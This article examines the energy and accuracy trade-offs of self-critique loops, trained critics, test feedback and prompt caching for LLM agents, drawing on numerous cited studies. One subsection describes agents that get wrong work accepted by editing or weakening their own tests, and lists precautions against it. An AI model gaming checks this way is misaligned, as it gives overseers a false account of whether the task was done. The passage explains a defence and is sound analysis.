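The last two columns follow from the published figures. GPT-4.1-mini uses the least estimated energy per fixed bug and Opus the most, but the order reverses when the models are ranked by output tokens per fixed bug. The energy ranking therefore comes from the assumed energy per token, which is 14 times as high for Opus as for GPT-4.1-mini and five times as high for GPT-5.3-codex as for GPT-4.1-mini.

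The larger problem is that the estimate leaves out input, which made up over 99% of the tokens in this study. If an average input token used even 1% as much energy as an output token, counting input would roughly double the total. The omission probably favors GPT-4.1-mini most, since it took more than twice as many steps as Opus and built up more history. Ruf and colleagues say that counting input might narrow or even reverse its advantage, and they treat their figures as lower bounds.

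The success results are more reliable. On the 45 bugs that all three models completed, GPT-5.3-codex fixed every bug that Opus fixed, plus six more. GPT-4.1-mini failed on three-quarters of the bugs despite taking the most steps, so extra steps did not make up for a weaker model. All the bugs came from two software projects, though, so the ranking might differ on other projects.

The carbon estimates depend heavily on the grid. The mathematics calls ran in Ireland, where the researchers assumed 348 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh, and electricity caused about 91% of the estimated emissions with three calls. The coding agents ran in Sweden, at 26 grams per kWh, and electricity caused only about 55% of the estimated emissions for GPT-5.3-codex. The rest was a fixed amount added for each token.

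### More reflection, wider search or a larger model

Kim and colleagues measured diminishing returns when they let tool-using Reflexion agents reflect for longer on the Wikipedia questions. Accuracy rose four percentage points when the average time per question increased from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds. Starting from 56 seconds, the same gain took another 269.5 seconds, 31 times as much added time as the first gain.

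Running time roughly tracked energy use on their machine. At the most accurate settings, the graphics chip averaged about 230 W with Reflexion and 215 W with LATS, the tree-search agent. At 230 W, the earlier four points took about 0.6 Wh per question and the later four about 17 Wh.

A small number of questions caused much of the waste. As the researchers allowed agents more steps, accuracy and average time levelled off, but the slowest questions kept taking longer because the agents used every step allowed. Adding worked examples to the prompt was more worthwhile than allowing more steps. Up to a point, the examples made ReAct agents both more accurate and faster, since the agents needed fewer steps.

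Searching several branches at once worked better than reflecting for longer. When LATS considered 16 possible next steps at a time instead of one, its accuracy rose by 14.4 points and its average time fell by 196 seconds. A wider search can find a good path sooner, and the chip can process the branches as a batch. The energy saving was probably smaller than the time saving, and would be smaller still on a busy server, where other users' requests would fill the batch anyway.

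The value of a larger model depended on the agent. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion-parameter one raised Reflexion's accuracy from 38% to 67% and increased its energy use 8.4-fold. With LATS, the larger model raised accuracy only from 80% to 82%, while energy per correct answer rose about sevenfold, from 28.5 to 193 Wh. Each additional correct answer from LATS took almost 7 kWh, if the two-point difference is real. The small model needed more tokens to reach high accuracy, but it ran on one chip instead of eight.

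Ruf's mathematics results are similar, since a small model with some extra computation roughly matched a larger one while using less estimated energy. In the coding study, however, the small model could not match the larger one, however many steps it took. Extra computation can replace a larger model only when the small one can sometimes produce the right answer and has a way to identify it.

### Why a critique can make an answer worse

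In early reports of successful self-correction, the model often had help that a real user could not provide. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that several experiments, including those with Reflexion, had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Without correct answers to determine when to stop revising, accuracy fell. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of critique and revision, and 89% after two rounds, which took five calls instead of one. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop, the score rose to 97.5%. Kim and colleagues generally ran the agents' original code, so their Reflexion results may also rely on correct answers. A real agent without those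 answers could gain even less from long reflection.

Huang and colleagues found two ways to get the same improvements with less computation. The first is to take a simple vote among independent answers. With nine responses per problem, voting solved 88.2% of the school mathematics problems, while debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, solved 83.0%. The second is to write a better first prompt. On a task that requires text containing a list of given concepts, they reran the original Self-Refine prompts, and seven calls raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. Putting the full instructions in the first prompt gave 81.8 in one call, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

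These models are now old, but the arithmetic behind the failures still applies. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates two effects of a revision. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

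Llama 3.1 70B, for example, answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. A revision corrected 35% of its 349 wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its 2,921 correct ones. Because it started with so many more correct answers, it still spoiled 159 and corrected only 122, which lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

With the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 70%, the revision would have gained 6.7 points. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point:

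initial accuracy = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

The figure here is about 87%. As models' first answers improve, self-critique will help them less unless they also become much better at leaving correct answers alone. Each round will still use at least as much energy.

Zhang tested 29 open models on up to three tasks each, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations. It did worst on the reading questions, where it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most on school mathematics, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though revision changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. That starting score is very low for this model, so revision may partly have made up for a poor first prompt or a badly formatted answer.

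The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral request lowered it the least. Forceful requests to change the answer spoiled more answers than they fixed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a similar result for agents, which damaged verified, correct work in six kinds of task when someone told them it was faulty. Telling a critic to find a mistake may therefore cause the model to make one.

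### Whether current reasoning models correct themselves

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and much of the checking now happens there, within a single call. A separate round of critique may therefore repeat checks the model has already made. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes the reasoning-effort setting that many providers offer, which lets users choose how much the model reasons.

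Most of this internal checking doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and counted everything after the first answer in each solution as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

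The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what an efficient system would do.

Reflection can still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped at the first answer and on solutions that continued to a sixth. Training on the longer solutions raised final accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. A model can therefore learn from examples of checking without having to do as much checking itself when it is used.

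Self-correction does not look any better on harder, less familiar problems. On picture puzzles in *AhaPro* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected three of its 99 wrong first answers. It also changed three correct answers to wrong ones, so its overall score stayed the same.

Self-critique helps most on tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models for true-or-false values that would satisfy a logical formula. A model can check its answer by substituting the values into the formula. One revision raised accuracy from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 79% to 93% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

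Expert-level exam questions offer no such check. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one point. In a word-association game, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. A critic that asks for changes nearly every time probably isn't distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

Stav and colleagues did find a significant improvement on every benchmark when they pooled the five models, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports substantial gains, especially on complex tasks. The larger gains there fit Zhang's formula, since a model that gets most answers wrong has more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to spoil. However, Stav's team did not compare critique with using the same number of calls for independent attempts and a vote, so their results show that a second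 call can help, but not that critique is the best use for it.

### Feedback from tests and tools

A failed test gives the model information it could not get by rereading its own code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds strong evidence that models can repair code with this kind of feedback, and describes a failing test as a counterexample that anyone can run. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) argues that the benefit should come from outside evidence rather than from a second look at the failed program.

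The test must be independent of the code, though. When a model writes both, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the program, and according to the survey, such tests are often unreliable. In the invoice repair from the opening section, an agent that wrote code assuming the date field was always present would be unlikely to test for a missing date.

Even when feedback is good, acting on it may not be the best use of another call. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small code models the same budget either to repair a failed program or to write a new one without seeing the old one. Writing a new one worked better. Other researchers had reported that very small models benefit more from real test results than from meaningless feedback, but that advantage also disappeared in this comparison. Seeing the failed program may lead the model to repeat its mistake. The model also has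 less to read when it starts again, so each call should use less energy, but the agent still needs a test to recognise the program that works.

The same paper cites recent work in which barring leading models from running code lowered their accuracy only slightly and used substantially fewer tokens. If that result holds more widely, tests are least useful to the strongest models, because they make fewer mistakes that a test would catch.

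Feedback also doesn't help if the model fails to act on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave agents a tool that checks whether the web links in their answers work. With GPT-5.1, 87% of answers were finished within two or three rounds, and only 0.6% of the final links were dead. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected. After as many as 14 rounds, 7.5% of its links were still dead.

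The gains from test-based repair also shrink with each round. *SAFEdit* (2026), a system for editing code, stops after three rounds because earlier studies had found little benefit from more than a modest number. Accuracy on Ruf's mathematics problems levelled off after a similar number of rounds, although those problems had no tests.

### Why longer runs are not more successful

An agent can use very different amounts of energy on the same task, even with the same model and instructions. In *Tokens and Greens*, Balani writes that runs of the same task can differ up to 30-fold in tokens, and that using more tokens does not make an agent more accurate. The 30-fold figure comes from the study by Bai and colleagues, described earlier, in which eight models each tried to fix 500 software bugs four times.

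A thirty-fold difference is the extreme. On average, across four runs of an identical request, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, so an energy figure based on a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each bug by cost to see whether the extra tokens helped. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. The more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files far more often, so much of the extra energy probably went into repeated work.

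Long runs do not necessarily cause failure. An agent that has misunderstood a bug will keep searching, so the mistake may cause both the long run and the failure. Stopping such a run early would save energy but not fix the bug. Comparing runs on the same bug at least rules out the simplest explanation, that runs using more energy fail only because their bugs are harder.

Human estimates of a bug's difficulty are little help in predicting how many tokens an agent will use to fix it. About 7% of the bugs that experts expected to fix in under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug they expected to need more than an hour.

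The models also used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them fixed than on the 230 that all of them fixed. The difference was less than half a million tokens per bug for GPT-5, but about two million for Kimi K2, an open model that used the most tokens of the eight and fixed the fewest bugs.

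## Using small models and tests as critics

A critic judges an agent's answer, or one of its steps, and the agent stops or revises depending on the verdict. Most loops use the main model as the critic because it is already running. This uses a lot of energy for a yes-or-no answer, since the model has to reread the history of the run and usually writes a long judgement before reaching a verdict.

The table estimates the energy of one check for a coding agent with a history of 60,000 tokens, using Couch's energy factors from earlier for the main model and a twentieth of those factors for a small model. The twentieth comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, which states that a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less energy and time to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper cites that range from other work and reports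 no measurements of its own.

| Critic | Energy of one check |
|---|---|
| Main model, history cached, 1,000-token judgement | 4.3 Wh |
| Main model, nothing cached, 1,000-token judgement | 25.4 Wh |
| Small model, nothing cached, 1,000-token judgement | 1.3 Wh |
| Small model, nothing cached, one-word verdict | 1.2 Wh |
| Small model, 55,000 tokens cached, one-word verdict | 0.2 Wh |

The main model can reuse its cache for a check only if the critic's instructions come after the history. Putting "you are a strict reviewer" at the top makes the check use six times as much energy. A small model cannot use the main model's cache, because its different weights produce different keys and values. Its first check therefore uses about a third as much energy as a check by a well-cached main model, rather than a twentieth. Later checks use much less if the server keeps the small model's own cache.

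### When a check saves energy

Take an agent that would otherwise always run one more round of critique and revision. A cheap check now comes first. If the critic accepts the answer, the agent stops, and if it rejects the answer, the round goes ahead. The check saves energy when:

p × R > C + M

Here p is the chance that the check avoids the round, R is the energy the round would use, C is the energy the check uses, and M is the expected extra energy used because of the critic's mistakes.

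When the critic rejects a right answer, the agent runs a round it did not need, which lowers p. When the critic accepts a wrong answer, the agent stops although another round might have fixed it. If q is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of right answers the critic rejects, and a the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

p = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × a

M = (1 − q) × a × f × L

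where f is the chance that the round would have fixed a wrong answer, and L is the energy someone later uses to put the answer right.

In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained an open model with 30 billion parameters to read the full log of a coding agent's run and judge whether the patch works. On 43,445 test runs, the model rejected 15% of the successful ones and accepted 36% of the failed ones.

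The other numbers in this example are assumptions. An agent attempts 100 coding tasks at 100 Wh each and gets 60 right. Another round uses 30 Wh and fixes 30% of wrong answers, and a check by the critic uses 2 Wh. The critic accepts 51 of the 60 right answers and about 14 of the 40 wrong ones, so the agent skips 65 rounds and saves 1,950 Wh, minus the 200 Wh used by the checks. The critic also rejects nine right answers, which leads to 270 Wh of needless rounds.

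Another round would have fixed about 4.2 of the 14 wrong answers the critic accepts. If correcting each of these later takes 100 Wh, they add 420 Wh in total, or 4.2 Wh per task. The left side of the formula is then 0.65 × 30 = 19.5 Wh and the right side is 2 + 4.2 = 6.2 Wh, so the critic saves 13.3 Wh per task.

| Policy | Total energy | Right answers | Energy per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
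| Stop after the first attempt | 10,000 Wh | 60 | 167 Wh |
| Another round for every task | 13,000 Wh | 72 | 181 Wh |
| Another round only if the critic rejects | 11,250 Wh | 67.8 | 166 Wh |

The table leaves out the energy used for later repairs. Running the round for every task adds 12 right answers at 250 Wh each, while running it only after a rejection adds about eight at 160 Wh each. Using the critic saves 1,750 Wh but yields 4.2 fewer right answers, so it stops saving energy overall if repairing each missed answer later takes more than about 417 Wh, enough to run a 30-watt laptop for nearly 14 hours. On energy alone, the critic is clearly the better choice here, although a company may have other reasons to want those four answers.

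A critic also keeps revision from spoiling some right answers. If a round of revision spoiled 5% of the right answers it touched, revising everything would spoil three of the 60. With the critic, the agent revises only nine of them and would spoil about one every two hundred tasks. The gap in right answers would then shrink from 4.2 to 1.7.

Under the same assumptions, using the main model to decide which answers to accept can use more energy than it saves. Even a critic that never made a mistake would accept 60 answers and avoid only 18 Wh of rounds per task, while an uncached check by the main model uses 25.4 Wh.

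### Tests and type checkers

For code, the critic that uses the least energy is often a type checker or a test rather than a language model. A type checker examines a program without running it and reports errors such as passing a date to a function that takes text. A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. The agent's software can start both automatically after an edit, which avoids a model call to request them.

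On a machine drawing 700 W, a ten-second check uses about 1.9 Wh, including the power drawn by any idle graphics chip. A test suite that takes an hour on the same machine uses 700 Wh, far more than any check in the first table. It therefore makes sense to run the type checker first, then the tests that cover the edited code, and the full suite once at the end. It is most important to avoid repeating the few long runs, since they took most of the tool time in the coding logs described earlier.

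Type checkers accept any program whose types fit, including one that calculates the wrong total. Tests catch more, but only in the cases their author thought of. Many real tasks have no ready-made test of success, and Hu and Chong give this as their reason for training a model to judge instead. Their critic still depends on tests indirectly, because its training used unit-test results to identify which runs had succeeded.

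### Small models that only give a score

A scoring model reads an answer and outputs a number, so it avoids the energy used in decoding. The best-documented example is Weaver, which combines 33 open models of up to 72 billion parameters (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*). Each model is unreliable, and some are much worse than others, so a plain average of their scores works poorly.

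Weaver estimates how reliable each judge is from how often the judges agree. If two judges make their mistakes independently, then:

chance that both accept = s × a₁ × a₂ + (1 − s) × b₁ × b₂

where s is the share of answers that are right, a₁ and a₂ are the judges' chances of accepting a right answer, and b₁ and b₂ their chances of accepting a wrong one. The researchers can count how often each pair agrees, and they estimate s from a small sample with known answers. With enough pairs, they can solve for the remaining unknowns and give the better judges more weight. The independence assumption is only approximate, since similar models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

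Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 72.2%, and using Weaver to select the answer raised it to 87.7%.

Running 33 judges on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger system. They trained a single model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score, and it kept about 98% of the full system's accuracy. The paper's headline 99.97% reduction in computation covers only the judging. Total computation per question, including writing the answers, fell by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations).

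The comparison with majority voting is more useful because few people would run 33 judges. On hard science questions, the small scorer beat voting by 23 points and added 0.57% to the computation needed to write the answers. The computation figures count operations, and nobody measured energy. Operation counts predict energy better for a model that only reads than for one that writes, because reading keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

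Even with a small critic, generating 100 answers takes a lot of computation. On those science questions, accuracy rose from 43% with one answer to 72% with 100 answers and the small scorer, so computation per right answer rose about 60-fold.

Scoring also works on whole agent runs. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Using its scores to stop early on SWE-bench gave a gain of 17.7 percentage points with 83% fewer attempts. The study did not measure energy, but energy use probably fell by almost as much, because each attempt takes dozens of calls to a large model and the critic is small.

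### Critics that write out their reasoning

Written judgements are more expensive, and they have to compete with simply answering again. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses of computation at equal budgets. If a model writes S solutions and judges each one V times, and a judgement is λ times as long as a solution, then:

computation = S × (1 + λV)

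in units of one solution. Their trained critic wrote judgements twice as long as the solutions. Eight solutions with four judgements each therefore take as much computation as 72 solutions without any, and 72 solutions are enough for a good majority vote.

Singhi and colleagues compared having a model judge candidate answers with taking a majority vote among them. On competition mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, judging needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat the best voting result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judging needed four times as much to match voting. These estimates count only output tokens, so they leave out the computation a critic uses to read the answers. Including it would probably favor voting further.

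Training the critic narrowed the gap, cutting the computation it needed to reach the same accuracy to as little as one-sixteenth. Judging also helped more on the hardest problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. Two correct patches for the same bug rarely look alike, so coding agents usually need some kind of critic.

### Small models as advisers

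A critic can also save energy by steering an agent away from an approach that isn't working. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to read a coding agent's run every five or ten steps and write a sentence or two of advice. The small critics learned by imitating Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model. They point out problems such as repeating a failed command, and leave the code to the agent.

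The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified for two agents. The last column follows from the rounded costs, so it is approximate.

| Agent | Critic | Bugs fixed | Cost per task | Cost per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 20.0% | $0.08 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Trained 8B model | 25.2% | $0.03 | $0.12 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.2% | $0.17 | $0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 8.8% | $0.05 | $0.57 |
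| Qwen3-32B | Trained 8B model | 13.8% | $0.04 | $0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8% | $0.28 | $1.04 |

The small critic lowered the total cost because the agent needed fewer steps. Opus helped the agents fix far more bugs, but its calls cost more than they saved. Gandhi and colleagues calculated these costs from token counts and prices, so the figures are only a rough guide to energy use.

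The 4-billion-parameter critic helped only after training. The untrained version lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained version raised it to 34.8%. When the untrained 8-billion-parameter model found a fault, its feedback was almost always to run the tests, whatever had gone wrong.

These agents are weak by current standards, so advice could improve them a lot. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic tends to help less as the agent's own success rate rises. At the other extreme, an agent built on the small Qwen3.5-9B solved none of the tasks in a difficult benchmark, with or without a critic.

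The Nvidia paper also argues for using small models in most other agent roles. Many of an agent's calls are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in the fields of a tool request or summarising a standard document. The paper suggests logging these calls, removing private data, grouping similar ones and training a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples from each group. The large model then handles only the calls that need broad knowledge.

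One valid objection, according to the paper, is that a specialised model is harder to keep busy. Fortuna and colleagues' formula gives about 1.6 joules per output token for a 7-billion-parameter model serving two requests at once. That is ten times what Chung and colleagues measured for a 32-billion-parameter model serving 512 at once, although part of the difference comes from the newer chip Chung and colleagues used. The paper's counterargument is that scheduling software is getting better at sharing chips among several models. An operator with little traffic may still be better off sending its checks to a busy shared service.

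### Choosing which steps to check

Checking every step can use more energy than the work itself. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifying a single output could cost up to 53.2 times as much as producing it, depending on the task and the method. More expensive methods were not always more accurate, and verification often left the answer unchanged.

To find out which steps are worth checking, the researchers damaged one step at a time and reran the rest of the workflow. Across more than 15,000 runs, they changed the step's instructions, deleted its history or replaced its output. Faults in the last step harmed the final result most, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most harmful, since a misread task affects everything that follows. Among the middle steps, those that combined several earlier results were the most vulnerable.

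Sherlock allocates a fixed checking budget in that order, and a small trained model chooses how to check each step. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than in the same workflows without checks, and checking cost 26% less than with a system that searches for good workflows by trial and error. Ro and colleagues reported cost and time but not energy use.

The system also saves time by starting the next steps before the check has finished, but this wastes energy when the check changes the answer and those steps have to be discarded. If the check changes 30% of answers and the agent has already used 20 Wh on later steps, it wastes an average of 6 Wh per answer. Waiting uses less energy, unless the chip would sit idle in the meantime.

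A cascade saves energy in a different way, by sending only the doubtful cases to an expensive critic. If the cheap critic is unsure about a share u of answers:

energy per answer = cheap check + u × strong check

If every answer gets a 1.3 Wh check and the one in five still in doubt also gets a 25.4 Wh check from a strong critic, the average is 6.4 Wh per answer, about a quarter of the energy of using the strong critic every time. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends this arrangement for agents in general, with small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases.

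If a small critic passes only the answers it is unsure about to a stronger critic, a wrong answer that it accepts with high confidence never gets a second check. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that off-the-shelf judges often have poorly calibrated scores and accept many wrong answers, so an operator should set the threshold for "unsure" using tasks with known results.

### Critics on unfamiliar tasks

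A small critic may learn to recognize failure on one benchmark but miss it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing on real work. They ranked a successful piece of work above a failed one 45 to 48% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Weaver's small scorer has a similar limit. When trained on 80% of the hard science questions, it picked a correct answer for 71.8% of questions, but when trained on only 5%, it did so for 42.6%, no better than taking the first answer.

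Wang and colleagues addressed this by training the critic on real use, but users rarely report whether the work was good. Only 4% of their 151,837 pieces of work had a label showing how much of the agent's code survived into the final version. They therefore had a large model check every piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user, and trained the critic to predict these features as well as code survival.

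Gandhi and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained their critic only on Python, but it raised the success rates of both Qwen agents by two percentage points on 300 tasks in nine other languages. That is six extra tasks per agent, which is hopeful but not proof. Anyone adopting a critic can test it more directly by measuring r and a on a sample of their own tasks and putting them into the break-even formula.

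### Agents that satisfy the critic without solving the task

When an agent revises its work until a critic accepts it, each wrong attempt is another chance for the critic to make a mistake. Hu and Chong's critic accepts 36% of failed runs. If its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of three wrong attempts 74% of the time. An agent that can edit its own tests can also get a wrong answer accepted by weakening them.

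Opera records each problem with a fixed condition for calling it solved, and tracks separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the problem went away. In one example, the agent added the safeguard the critic had asked for, but the required test still failed, so the problem stayed open. Opera requires results from running the code before it closes a problem in the program's behaviour.

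With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, Opera raised success on a set of command-line tasks from 65.9% to 73.8%. The next best critic reached 71.9%, and results varied by several points between runs, so Opera's extra tracking may not explain much of the gain. Opera's default critic was a large model, GPT-5.6-Sol, so the results do not show that the method saves energy. Simpler precautions, such as capping the number of attempts, keeping the test files read-only, and holding back some tests for a final check, use very little energy.

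### The energy of training a critic

Training a critic can use far more energy than the critic saves in a small deployment. Hu and Chong's model took about 70,000 chip-hours to train. Assuming 500 W per chip, including its share of the server, that is 35 MWh. If each check saved 13.3 Wh, as in the worked example, it would take about 2.6 million tasks to save as much energy as the training used. A popular coding service might reach that number quickly, but a single company might never reach it.

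Most critics take much less energy to train. According to the Nvidia paper, adapting a small model takes only a few GPU-hours. Ten GPU-hours at 700 W would use 7 kWh, which the savings from about 530 tasks would offset. The total is higher because it includes failed experiments and the large models that label the training data, and none of these studies reports that energy.

Bahi and colleagues also find few published measurements of the energy used in fine-tuning, but those that exist put it far below training a model from scratch, which took an estimated 1,287 MWh for GPT-3. They warn that the total energy used in fine-tuning could still become significant if many organisations each train their own versions. Sharing one critic spreads its training energy over many users. Wang and colleagues have released their models, as have Hu and Chong.

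## Caching and shorter contexts

Most of the tokens an agent processes are old text that it sends again with every call. To reduce the energy this text uses, the server can reuse the computation from the last time it processed the text, or the program can send less of it. For coding agents, reusing computation probably saves more than half the energy without changing the answers. Sending less text is riskier, because cutting the history can force the server to recompute what remains.

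### How a server reuses text

In the earlier five-call example, a model drafts a short report and then criticises and revises it twice. In the first call, the server processes the 1,000-token prompt and stores its keys and values in blocks. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes how two widely used serving programs find those blocks again. vLLM looks them up by a hash, a short code calculated from the text so far, and SGLang keeps a tree in which requests with the same beginning share a branch.

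The second call has 1,500 tokens. The server compares them with its stored text from the first token onwards, finds that the first 1,000 match, and runs prefill only on the other 500. It also stores the keys and values of those 500, so the third call can skip prefill for all 1,500 tokens.

| Call | Input tokens | Already stored | Processed afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
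| 2. Critique | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3. Revision | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 4. Critique | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 5. Revision | 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |

The table counts each reply as new text when the program first sends it back. A server that also stores the keys and values it computed while writing the reply could avoid reprocessing most of those tokens.

### How much energy caching saves

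The five calls use about 44 Wh without caching, according to Yan and colleagues' price-based energy factors. The 2,500 output tokens account for 27 Wh of this. Caching 7,000 of the input tokens cuts the total by a quarter, to about 33 Wh.

The same factors gave the 80.7% saving mentioned earlier for the 60 tasks that Yan's team ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The longest task took 103 calls and 8.4 million tokens. The two results differ mainly because input has a different share of the energy:

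saving = input's share of energy without caching × share of input cached × (1 − c)

where c is the energy of a cached token divided by that of a new one, here 10%. Input accounts for 40% of the uncached energy in the five-call example, so the saving is 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.9, or 25%. For OpenClaw, input accounts for 95% of the energy and the server had cached about 95% of it, so the same multiplication gives 81%. A loop that writes long critiques of a short prompt therefore gains little from caching, while an agent that reads many files and writes short commands gains a great deal.

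Both savings estimates assume that energy follows prices. Cho and colleagues instead fitted their factors to measured GPU energy. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on a B200 chip, a new input token took 0.034 joules, a cached one 0.002 and an output token 3.5. An output token used about 100 times the energy of a new input token, whereas the price-based factors assume six times. With the measured factors, caching saves only about 2% of the energy in the five-call example.

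Even these factors give a large saving for a coding agent. Cho's single agent read 2.59 million cached tokens per bug and used 16 Wh. Prefilling all those tokens instead would have raised the total to about 39 Wh, so caching saved roughly 59%. The true saving is probably larger, since prefill takes more energy per token when the context is long.

Two formula-based estimates give similar savings. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that, without caching, an agent's request uses 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. Caching reduces this to 4.8 times, a saving of 63%. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that a typical Claude Code request with 153,000 cached tokens uses 11.5 Wh, compared with 30.1 Wh if the server had to process everything afresh, a saving of 62%.

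The three studies differ on where the remaining energy goes. Pizzini Cavagna's team attributes 86% of it to reading stored keys and values during decoding, and the Vartziotis model implies about 94%. In Cho's measured runs, cached tokens account for only about 9%. Cho's agents had shorter histories, and their models may store less per token. The Vartziotis team tested its formula only on requests with 500 input tokens. Even with a perfect cache, shortening the context could save a lot of energy if the true share is near 90%, but little if it is near 9%.

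### Time, throughput and measured energy

Kim and colleagues at KAIST tested caching on agents with much shorter contexts, of up to about 4,000 tokens. Caching cut prefill time by an average of 58.6% but the total time for model calls by only 15.7%, because the model spent most of its time generating output.

Caching had a far greater effect on a busy server, which could handle 5.62 times as many ReAct tasks per second but only 1.03 times as many chat requests. Without caching, the long prefills delayed decoding for every other request on the chip. The KAIST team did not measure the energy saved. If the server draws about the same power either way, energy per task would fall by roughly 80% on a full server and much less on a server with few users.

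*PrefixBench-H100* (2026) measured the energy used by 40 requests that shared their first 8,192 tokens and ran one after another. Reusing the cached computation for those tokens cut the energy per request with vLLM by 24%, from 443 to 337 joules, because the chip drew 9% less power and the run was 16% shorter. The paper also reports a 31% saving for vLLM, which does not match these measurements.

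Caching speeds up agents more on weaker hardware, where prefill takes longer. In *EfficientAgent* (2026), caching made a set of coding tasks 11.1 times faster on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and 2.19 times faster on two H800 data-centre chips.

### How an agent loses its cache

The most avoidable loss of cache reuse comes from editing or replacing text near the top of the context. If a program writes the current time in the first line of its instructions, later calls can't reuse the cache beyond that line. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that some agents reused up to 99% of their input from the cache, while a research agent that rearranged its context at every turn reused 1% or less. Programs can avoid this loss by putting fixed text first and adding anything that changes at the end.

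*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that it cut costs by 41 to 80%. Caching everything sometimes made the agents slower, because the service also stored tool results that no later call would use. Caching only the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start, improved cost and speed most consistently.

Caches also expire during pauses in a session. From the TraceLab logs of Claude Code and Codex, Zhang and Cao calculated that 96% of a call's input came from the cache after a pause of less than a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes, and 17% after more than an hour. With Couch's energy factors, the median coding call described earlier uses about 5 Wh when its history is cached and 47 Wh when it is not.

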